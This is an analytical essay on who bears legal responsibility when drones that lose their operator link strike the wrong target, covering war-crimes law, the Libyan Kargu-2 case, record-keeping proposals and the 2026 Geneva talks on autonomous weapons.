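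In the earlier example with 55 vehicles, the searching drone hit a civilian vehicle about a third of the time. A commander who knew this and launched one drone took a serious risk but could not be sure that a civilian would die. If he launched twenty searches, the chance of at least one civilian hit would be over 99.9%. A prosecutor could argue that he knew a civilian would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that every long bombing campaign is also virtually certain to kill somebody by mistake, and that the crime concerns a particular attack. I doubt a court would convict on the combined probability alone, but a one-in-three error rate would be strong evidence that the commander didn't care what he hit.

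The table applies different legal standards to a commander who knows about that error rate and orders the searches anyway.

| Legal basis | State of mind required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, attacking civilians | Intent; scholars dispute whether accepting a likely result is enough | Probably no conviction |
| Protocol I, Article 85 | "Wilfully", which the ICRC takes to include recklessness | Possible conviction if the attack killed or injured civilians |
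| National law on careless killing | Negligence, in some countries | Varies; soldiers have immunity for acts that comply with the law of war |
| Military discipline | Breach of orders or of a duty of care | The easiest penalty to impose |

It therefore matters which court hears the case. Russia and the United States don't belong to the International Criminal Court. Ukraine joined in January 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. A Ukrainian drone operator would most likely be tried in a Ukrainian court, if at all.

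### The operator and the commander

The operator in the ambulance version has committed no crime, because he attacked a lawful target and could not have stopped the drone. If he had a working abort command, saw the ambulance and did nothing, he might have committed one. This is uncertain because states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule for crimes committed by failing to act, and no war crime consists simply of neglecting precautions. Such neglect can, however, help prove that an attacker meant to hit civilians. For the tracking error, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator knew about the fault and counted on it or accepted it.

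When a weapon searches for a target after losing its link, the more important person in law is usually the commander who allowed crews to switch that mode on. He can be guilty of ordering an unlawful attack if he had the required intent. He can also be guilty through command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies it to a military commander who knew or "should have known" that his forces were committing crimes. That standard is much lower than intent, so some lawyers see it as the way to hold commanders liable for using autonomous weapons carelessly.

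Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that command responsibility fails here because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one without intentions. The commander must also have had effective control, and the organisation lists communication interruptions among the events that may prevent him from calling off an attack.

The answer to the argument about effective control is that the commander's subordinates are the crew, not the drone. He controls the crew completely until launch, and losing the link to a drone doesn't reduce that control. But if the crew was only reckless, and recklessness is not enough for the crime, then the crew has committed no crime that the commander should have prevented. The lower standard in Article 28 applies to what he knew about his subordinates' crimes and doesn't make a reckless attack a crime.

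Command responsibility could still matter after the first incident. Human Rights Watch asks whether a commander who learns that one robot attacked unlawfully is on notice about every robot with the same programming. He surely should be, because identical software is likely to repeat its error in similar conditions, whereas a commander learns little about the rest of his platoon when one soldier shoots a civilian. A commander who has read a report that trackers jump to passing vans can no longer claim that the next such error was unforeseeable. Some scholars cited by Bo and colleagues would also call a commander negligent if he knew of an update that made a weapon more accurate and didn't install it.

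### The weapons reviewer and the developer

Article 36 of Protocol I requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but states have agreed few standards for conducting these reviews. A lawyer assessing a target-lock module needs to know what it does when vehicles cross, when the picture degrades and when the link drops. The lawyer would learn almost nothing about the tracking error from the Ukrainian tests of September 2026, because their published scenario included no civilian vehicles.

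A careless reviewer is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime, but the review can help establish whether others are. If the review approves a drone for open roads and the manual says not to use its search mode in towns, as the review required, a commander who does so has ignored a written warning. Bo and colleagues report a suggestion that prosecutors could use this to prove intent or knowledge. A crew that follows the manual can normally rely on the people who tested the weapon. A new function that changes how the weapon attacks would probably require another review, so an army that adds area search to an approved target-lock drone shouldn't rely on the old one.

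It is difficult to hold a developer criminally liable when the tracker he wrote switches from its target to a van. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and hardly any developer writes a tracker for that purpose. Somebody must also have committed the crime that the developer assisted. If he did the work before the war began, a prosecutor may struggle to connect it to the conflict. That is less of an obstacle in Ukraine, where companies revise their software during the fighting, but several teams may have contributed the code and the training images.

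Civil claims face other barriers. According to Human Rights Watch, the US armed forces are immune from lawsuits over combat and over acts abroad. Their contractors are also immune if they build a weapon to the government's specifications and don't deliberately mislead the military. A contractor that hid a known tracking fault might lose that immunity in a claim over the design, but it could still rely on a separate immunity for wartime acts.

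### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations and can be attributed to it. Attribution is easy when soldiers launch the drone, because Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, considers this unquestionable. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, likewise finds that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility.

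A breach is harder to establish because, although the general rules don't require fault, the particular rule at issue may. If the ambulance strike was lawful, the state owes the medics' families nothing under these rules. If the American view of malfunctions is right, the state may also owe the van driver's family nothing, unless the army failed to test the tracker or take another precaution. The search is the most likely of the three to be a breach, because the army sent a weapon into traffic without enough verification. This holds even if no one can identify the officer at fault.

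A state might plead that jamming made it impossible to cancel the attack. International law accepts impossibility as an excuse in some cases, but not if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. An army that sends drones into an area it knows is jammed, with software set to finish the attack, has accepted that risk. Blaming the enemy for jamming the link, or a satellite company for switching off the service, does not help much either, because neither decided what the drone would do afterwards.

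A responsible state must stop the violation, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate and make full reparation. In practice, another government usually has to bring the claim. This leaves out victims whose own government launched the drone or doesn't want a dispute.

State and individual responsibility can apply to the same strike. Boutin describes them as complementary in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. A state that pays reparation still has no legal ground for refusing to prosecute an officer who meant to kill civilians.

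### The dispute over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch concludes from these obstacles that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap", in which nobody can be punished when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person had intended it. It accepts that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy, but argues that punishing individuals deters others and shows victims that their lives counted. It proposes banning weapons that select targets without meaningful human control. The argument therefore covers the search case but not the ambulance case, where a person selected the target.

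Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, had already rejected this view in a 2013 article, *"Out of the Loop"*. They argued that a lack of human control over one engagement doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. The person who programs the weapon and the person who decides to use it can both commit war crimes through it, as can commanders who should have stopped them. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* similarly places legal duties on people, not weapons. Under the manual, anyone using an autonomous weapon must refrain from an attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm, and precautions may matter more as the weapon's autonomous functions become more sophisticated.

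These replies work well against the idea that no person is responsible for what the machine does. Even after the link is lost, investigators can judge the decision to launch by what the crew knew about the traffic, the jamming and the software. But the replies don't fully deal with somebody who took a bad risk without wanting the result. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that a prosecutor still has to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is harder when the weapon behaves unpredictably. This difficulty should not always help the accused. Bo and colleagues ask whether using a weapon would be lawful at all if its design makes its effects impossible to foresee.

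Bo and colleagues take a middle position. They think existing law can hold people and states responsible, but that governments have left too much of it vague, including who must check what and how much each person needs to know. An army could settle some of this itself by recording who approved the search area, the time limit and the fallback mode. The record would be useful even if, as in the Libyan case, nobody could prove what the weapon did on its own.

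Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, agrees with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons will sometimes cause serious violations for which nobody is criminally liable. She doesn't think anybody should be if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. She would make the state pay instead, much as tort law makes companies pay for industrial accidents. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, argues that the whole law of armed conflict has a built-in gap, because nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm. This argument covers the two medics, whose families have no legal claim whether a drone or a shell killed them.

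A strike by a crewed aircraft supports her view that the gap is older than autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's data link had failed, so its crew could not send video to headquarters. The US military's investigation found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they had not known they were firing on a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced a criminal trial. Outsiders can't easily establish whether any army has held a similar inquiry into a drone that finished an attack alone, because, as Bo and colleagues note, states rarely share details of their investigations.

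Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither condemns nor deters anyone. Whether it deters depends on the amount. After Kunduz, the United States made voluntary payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, and a single Hornet drone also costs thousands of dollars. To change an army's choice of fallback mode, the payment for a civilian death would have to exceed the value to the army of the attacks it gives up by making its drones break off.

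## Libya, 2020, and the problem of proving what a weapon did alone

In 2020 Turkish-made drones attacked soldiers retreating from Tripoli, the Libyan capital. A year later, news reports described this as possibly the first time that a weapon had picked out people and attacked them by itself, but no published evidence settles whether people chose the drones' targets. A court would need to know that before it could judge anyone's fault for such an attack.

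### What the UN Panel wrote

The main source is a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. Turkey was supporting the UN-recognised government against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. According to the Panel, after the government began an offensive in late March 2020, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with rotors, made by the Turkish company STM. The Panel added that these systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

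That sentence describes how the weapons were set up, not an attack. A drone that doesn't need a link may still have one, and an operator may use it to pick the target. The Panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the soldiers, which suggests that operators were involved. The Panel did not separate the Kargu-2s' hits from those of the larger, remotely piloted drones.

The Panel also did not report that any Kargu-2 had lost its link. The jamming it described in the same paragraph came from a Turkish system, the Koral, and disabled Haftar's drones. The most famous case of a weapon attacking alone may therefore not have involved a lost link, although jammers can also disrupt their own side's drones, as Ukraine has found.

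The report also doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to those systems. The Verge applied it to Haftar's forces in an article that appears in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the ICRC.

The Panel cites confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies and social media commentary for its account of the fighting. Its annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. The Panel was investigating who had broken the embargo, so it had to show that Turkey had delivered the weapon, but not how crews had set the software. It also lists a Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition, among the weapons that reached the government side, so its remark about weapons that need no link may partly describe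 a design from the 1980s.

### What the press and the Turkish side made of it

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by claiming that a drone able to select targets on its own had attacked soldiers, and added "if confirmed" only in the next sentence. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that a drone may have killed people without anyone being consulted first. Much of the coverage drew on Zachary Kallenborn's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which was more careful. In a passage that KPBS (2021) quotes, he wrote that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone.

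Experts disagreed about how far the report supports this. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that machine-learning software played a part in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 can be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, so it is hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), expresses doubt that more technical detail would have made the story much clearer, because programming a drone for a mission is also a form of human control.

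Turkish officials and STM deny that the drones chose targets, but their accounts differ. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites unnamed Turkish military sources who confirmed that Kargu-2s had been in action in Libya several times. They said that the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that people also control the flight to the target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone strikes, The EurAsian Times reports, but the operator can cancel only while the link works.

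But STM has also said that Kargu drones can select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*, and Demir accepted that Turkey could field this capability. The denials may still be true, since an army can buy a weapon with a mode it never uses. Neither Turkey nor STM appears to have published a log or the settings from any Libyan flight to support the denials.

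### Why the record ends with the link

Even a government that wanted to prove its innocence might not have been able to. The operator station stops recording when a loitering munition loses its link, and if the munition works as intended, its warhead destroys any video stored on board after that. By contrast, a drone that fires a missile and flies home brings its data back.

Video from a bystander or another drone rarely shows whether a weapon attacked on its own. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. An analyst might notice that a dive was too smooth for a human pilot, but that would show only that software steered the drone. A drone with a target lock dives just as smoothly after a person has chosen the target.

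### The evidence that may survive

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings | The fallback mode, target types, area and time limit that the crew loaded | Whether the drone kept to them |
| Last received picture | What the operator could see, and often whether a target lock was on | Anything that happened afterwards |
| Operator station's log | The last command, and when contact ended | What the software did next |
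| Dud or captured drone | The parts, and perhaps stored settings and video | What other drones of the same type did |
| Software image (a copy of the installed program) | What the drone was able to do | Which functions the crew had switched on |
| Radio recordings | Whether a control signal was on the air | Who chose the target |
| Witnesses | The time and place, how long the drone circled and who was nearby | Whether anybody was controlling it |

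Investigators can learn more by combining these. Suppose a log shows that the operator locked onto a parked truck 1 km away and lost the link immediately. At 25 metres a second, the drone should have reached the truck in 40 seconds, but witnesses report that it hit a van on another road six minutes later. The drone didn't just finish the attack on the truck, and a drone falling out of control would be unlikely to hit a moving van. If the tracker had jumped from the truck to the van, driving at 60 km/h, the drone would have caught it within about two minutes. The six-minute delay therefore suggests that the software was searching for a target, and the launch settings would show whether the crew had allowed that.

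Outsiders couldn't make this comparison for Libya, because they had wreckage and confidential accounts but neither a log nor settings.

With a copy of the drone's software, investigators can also run its last pictures through the program and see whether it mistakes the van for a truck. They need the exact version the drone was using, which is difficult to get when developers revise their code during the fighting. Even if the program made the mistake in the test, that would show only that the drone could have made it.

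Captured drones are a biased sample because the ones that worked exploded. The enemy usually holds the wreckage and may publish only what suits it. Even an honest teardown may show only what the parts could do, as with the Russian drones that Ukraine examined.

Radio recordings alone can't prove whether a drone was acting on its own. If the usual frequency was silent, the operator may have used a satellite, a mobile network or a cable instead. If there was a signal, the operator may only have been watching the video while the software chose the target.

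### Stray drones in Estonia, Finland and Latvia

In 2026 several countries investigated drones that had strayed into their territory during Ukrainian attacks on Russia. On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that the head of Estonia's security service confirmed the drone was Ukrainian. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed the case seven months later without establishing where the drone came from or who was responsible, because the collision and explosion had destroyed too much of it.

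Finnish investigators got further with four drones that had come down in Finland in March and April. They concluded that the drones were Ukrainian and that wind and strong jamming of satellite navigation had pushed them off course. The prosecutor found no grounds for criminal liability, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. The investigators could rely partly on evidence from outside the drones, because the jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland had been detected at the time.

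*Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia and that a Ukrainian official blamed Russia for diverting drones with false navigation signals. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, then wrote that an investigation had proved that Russia diverted the drones deliberately. Intent is difficult to prove from a flight path, because a transmitter used to protect a Russian port could also send a drone into Latvia.

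All three cases concern satellite navigation. No government appears to have published an inquiry into a drone that chose the wrong target after losing its operator link. Such an inquiry would probably be harder than the Finnish one, because jamming and wind leave traces outside a drone, while the only direct record of software mistaking a van for a truck is on board.

### Sealed records of each attack

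In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann argue that inspectors can't confirm in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode, because its owner could load different software as soon as the inspectors leave. They therefore propose keeping better records and using them to check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

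For each attack, the operator station would save the video the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Software would then calculate a hash of this record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record but that cannot be used to reconstruct it. A sealed device would store the hash and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design would be public.

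The station would also send the hash over the operator link to a second glass box on the weapon, which would record when the weapon fired. If the hash reached the weapon and the command came before the shot, the station and the weapon were in contact and the command could have caused the shot. An international body would collect the hashes, while the army kept the recordings. If somebody later questioned an attack, the body could ask for the recording, recalculate its hash and compare it with the one collected earlier.

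The central register would be small. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so storing one for each of three million attacks a year would take less than 100 megabytes.

The scheme suits a drone that fires a missile and returns, but an FPV drone is itself the munition. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes that such weapons send their data to the station just before they strike, and that the station then calculate both hashes. The data won't arrive if jamming has already cut the link. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for weapons that destroy themselves still need work.

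How much this matters depends on what the drone was doing. The scheme works well if a pilot locks onto a truck before losing the link, because the station has already recorded the choice. If the tracker then jumps to a passing van, investigators can prove that a person chose the truck but can't explain why the drone hit the van. In an area search, no person chooses the target, so the station has no choice to record. A treaty could make the missing record itself a violation, but without one the army can blame the gap on jamming.

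A hash is so short that a drone might still be able to send one through heavy jamming. At 1,000 bits a second, a 32-byte hash takes about a quarter of a second to send, while a 20-kilobyte picture takes 160 seconds. But a hash is useful only for checking a recording that still exists, so sending one doesn't help if the warhead then destroys the recording.

An army could also cheat by flying unregistered drones, or by having an operator press a button to approve whatever the software had chosen. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. Altmann would also look for indirect signs, such as reactions too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

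Random checks would help against large-scale cheating. If 1% of registered attacks had no human command behind them, a check of 1,000 would almost certainly find at least one. At 0.1%, the chance would be 63%. Neither figure covers attacks by drones that were never in the register.

### Recorders on board and logs kept before launch

The obvious alternative is a recorder that survives the explosion. An airliner's flight recorder weighs several kilograms, which is more than many FPV drones could carry along with a warhead, and it is designed to survive crashes and fires rather than a warhead exploding beside it. A drone could instead drop a light memory capsule before its final dive, but in an attack behind enemy lines, the enemy would be most likely to find it.

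Altmann calls the extra cost of his scheme negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is convincing for a large drone that costs millions of dollars, but less so for a $450 FPV drone. If a recorder cost $45, fitting ten drones with recorders would cost as much as buying an eleventh drone, and a brigade short of drones would probably prefer the extra drone.

Other designs rely on special chips. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an onboard chip that checks a drone's manoeuvres against legal rules and sends back its records when the drone reconnects. A munition that has exploded cannot send back records, and the paper leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant hardware might let states verify how each other's drones make decisions. It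 acknowledges that a state could stop the verification at any time, although the arrangement might last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate by stopping too.

Encryption can reduce the risk that the enemy reads a captured recorder. The drone can lock its files with a key that only encrypts, while the key that decrypts them stays at headquarters. But then a prosecutor who recovers the drone can't read the files either unless the army that launched it cooperates. Even if the army split the decryption key with an outside body so that neither could open the files alone, it could still refuse to cooperate.

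A log made before launch avoids most of these problems. It adds no weight to the drone, the warhead can't destroy it, and the enemy can't capture it. It could contain the software version, the fallback mode, the permitted targets, the area, the time limit and the name of whoever approved them, much like the advance control directives Devitt proposes. The operator station should read the settings directly from the drone, because a form filled in by hand may not match what is loaded. If the station then sends a hash of the log to another office before take-off, nobody can rewrite the log after a bad strike without being detected.

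Such a log records what the crew permitted, so it can't show what the drone did, but it can narrow the possibilities. If the settings told the drone to fly home after losing its link and it destroyed a van six minutes later, either the drone malfunctioned or the log is false. Logs would also make the Pentagon's auditability requirement more useful, since investigators could check a particular flight as well as the weapon's development.

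### Who should be able to read the records

The army's own investigators would see the records first, but they have the least reason to publish anything embarrassing. Under Altmann's scheme, the international body could request recordings once they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. It could pick attacks at random or follow up on suspicions.

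Armies have a legitimate reason to want the delay, because video of how a drone found its target could help the enemy work out what the software recognises and how to paint a truck to avoid detection. This reason weakens as the software changes, so it justifies keeping a recording secret only temporarily.

Relatives of the dead would have no right to see the records under this scheme, and Altmann leaves open whether states would make them public. An independent national prosecutor or judge could examine the records in private and tell the family whether a person had chosen the target. This would help most when the launching state and the victims' government are enemies and neither believes the other's account.

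States could deposit hashes of their recordings without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is genuine. If Turkey had deposited hashes during the fighting in 2020, Demir could have released video of an operator choosing a target, and the intermediary could have confirmed that nobody had altered it since. Turkey could still have released only its most favourable recordings, but the intermediary would have known how many others there were, and journalists could have asked for them.

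## The Geneva negotiations and the ability to call off an attack

A treaty that required armies to record each attack could also limit what a drone may do after it loses its operator link. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention dates from 1980 and has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

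A group of governmental experts does the drafting. Its task from 2024 to 2026 was to agree on elements of an "instrument", which can mean either a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group adopted a text on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The text is not binding, and in November the parties gave the group two more years to turn it into an instrument.

### Provisions for a weapon nobody can reach

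The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December, covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of the target, so the text covers a drone that searches an area for military trucks. It does not cover a drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot marked, because the pilot selected the truck.

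The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Its more practical provisions only recommended that states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

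The "or" in the December draft let an army replace recall with a limit set before launch. For example, a drone with no abort command could comply if a timer made it ditch after 20 minutes. With "and" alone, the drone would also have needed a way for people to deactivate it, which jamming could have blocked.

The chair issued three more versions before the final report, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the last round of changes removed. Delegates gave their own accounts in a session on 8 September, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a machine transcript of it.

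| Provision | December 2025 draft | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with the law | Kept, in different words |
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | Recommended | Unconfirmed |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Recommended | Unconfirmed |
| No major change to mission settings without a person | Recommended | Absent, according to France |
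| Ethical considerations | Recommended | Removed |
| Predictability and reliability | Absent, but back by July 2026 | Removed |

Neither Human Rights Watch nor France lists the limits on duration and area or the deactivation clause among the losses. This is weak evidence that these clauses survived. But Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and that guidance included these clauses in the December draft.

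The timing of human control matters at least as much for a lost link. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. Italy's delegate said the adopted text recognises control exercised "directly or indirectly". If that includes decisions made before launch, a crew could meet the requirement even if it then lost contact with the drone for the rest of its flight.

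Human Rights Watch (2025) had argued against this, saying that people should exercise control at the time of the attack because only then can they compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. The objection is stronger for a drone that searches for half an hour than for a missile that hits within seconds of launch.

### The last two days of drafting

The requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable had already been dropped once. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) complained that the December draft omitted it, although an earlier draft had included it. The requirement was back by July, when the chair circulated a draft that the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a strong basis for negotiating a treaty.

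The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised version on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph that the Austrian delegate described as dealing with manufacturing, among other things. The chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against further cuts. The chair moved discussion of the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening.

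The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours reworking the text in a closed session, without cameras or civil society observers. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, the Post's sources said that the two delegations had made further cuts, removing three requirements: that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, summarizing the Post's report, adds that each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

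The Post relied on three unnamed people. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer its questions. Human Rights Watch supports part of the account on the record. It also reports the loss of predictability, reliability and ethics, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations, which he didn't name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The claim about human checks is less certain. Human Rights Watch does not mention it, and the December draft contained only a looser provision that a human should assess legal obligations.

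Losing the predictability requirement matters most for weapons without an operator link, because nobody can stop them if they behave unexpectedly. The chair said the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That helps, but a crew could meet this requirement while knowing that a drone is unreliable.

The Post also pointed out that the Pentagon's own directive contains requirements similar to the deleted ones. Washington may therefore be objecting to accepting them internationally. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to keep a military advantage.

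### Two more years

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, 163 states backed it. The parties to the convention met a month later for their Seventh Review Conference, which closed early on 21 November.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop",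 Julien Thöni, the conference president, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

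The gap between 163 states in October and about 100 in November is smaller than it looks, because the General Assembly has 193 members, far more than the convention, and a state can vote for "an instrument" without wanting it to be binding. Because the Assembly decides by vote, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested negotiating a treaty there if the convention stays blocked. India and South Africa warned against moving the work away from the convention. A treaty negotiated in the Assembly would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia could stay out.

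### Three positions, tested on a jammed drone

The ICRC wants to keep the ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It would also ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. This would exclude targets that are military only temporarily, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service before the strike. A radar would still be a military objective when the drone arrived, but a crew that had lost its link couldn't learn that the bus no longer was.

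Many states favour a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. The ICRC proposes the same structure with more prohibitions. The December draft is a fair example of the approach without those extra prohibitions. It limited attacks to "military objects", which could include a civilian van that an army is using.

Russia told the other parties in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control. The United States has been less negative. In March it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In September it praised the agreed paragraphs on control and judgement and asked for more work on how existing law applies. It opposes an immediate mandate for binding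 rules, so for now a drone crew would have the same duties under its position as under Russia's.

The table applies the three positions to a drone that has lost its link. Existing humanitarian law applies in every column.

| What the drone does | ICRC proposal | Two-tier approach, as in the December draft | Existing law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot marked | Outside the new rules | Outside the new rules | Allowed if the launch was lawful |
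| Searches an area for missile launchers | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Allowed if the crew took feasible precautions |
| Searches an area for supply trucks | Banned if the trucks are military only because of their use | Allowed within limits if the effects are foreseeable | Allowed if the crew took feasible precautions |
| Searches an area for soldiers | Banned | No specific ban | No specific ban |

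The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes the locked drone, so none of the proposals would restrict it any further, even during a four-minute chase toward a town. The ICRC's ban would also not apply if the pilot locked onto a soldier who then raised his hands in the last 20 seconds, when nobody can call the drone off, because the pilot selected him. Years of negotiation on autonomous weapons have therefore produced little on the lost-link weapon that Ukrainian crews use most. However, the rules could cover a drone that may switch to a similar truck after losing the marked one.

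The positions differ most in practice over supply trucks. An army truck built to carry ammunition may be military by nature, but a Kamaz, which civilian firms also use, is not. The ICRC's limit would rule out much of an autonomous campaign against Russian supply routes, but Ukraine could still search for launchers and radars with autonomous weapons. It could also attack Kamaz trucks if an operator selected each one.

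The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could search for people without a significant risk of violations. The drone might attack a wounded or surrendering soldier, and without a link no operator would see his raised hands. A state could reply that civilians have left a given trench line and that artillery can't detect surrender either. But unlike artillery, which is aimed at a place, the drone picks out individuals, and a wounded man lying in the open may be the easiest to find.

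A strict reading of the December draft could also rule out this search. If the software can't recognise surrender, its users may be unable to limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. But each army would make that judgement about its own weapon, with much more room for judgement than a specific ban would leave.

### What could replace a working link

A simpler rule would require a working link until impact, but neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposal includes such a rule, and Ukraine would have good reason to reject it. Russia could make a Ukrainian attack unlawful by switching on a jammer, as could SpaceX by lowering a speed limit. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable would comply only within about 50 km, and even a Hornet with good satellite coverage can lose its connection in the final dive. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, could refuse to join and keep launching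 drones that need no link.

A narrower duty, similar to the rule the Pentagon dropped in 2023, would require the link only while a person selects the target. Ukrainian crews could use target lock under jamming. A drone that lost contact before anyone had chosen a target would have to break off, so Ukraine would lose some attacks deep behind the front.

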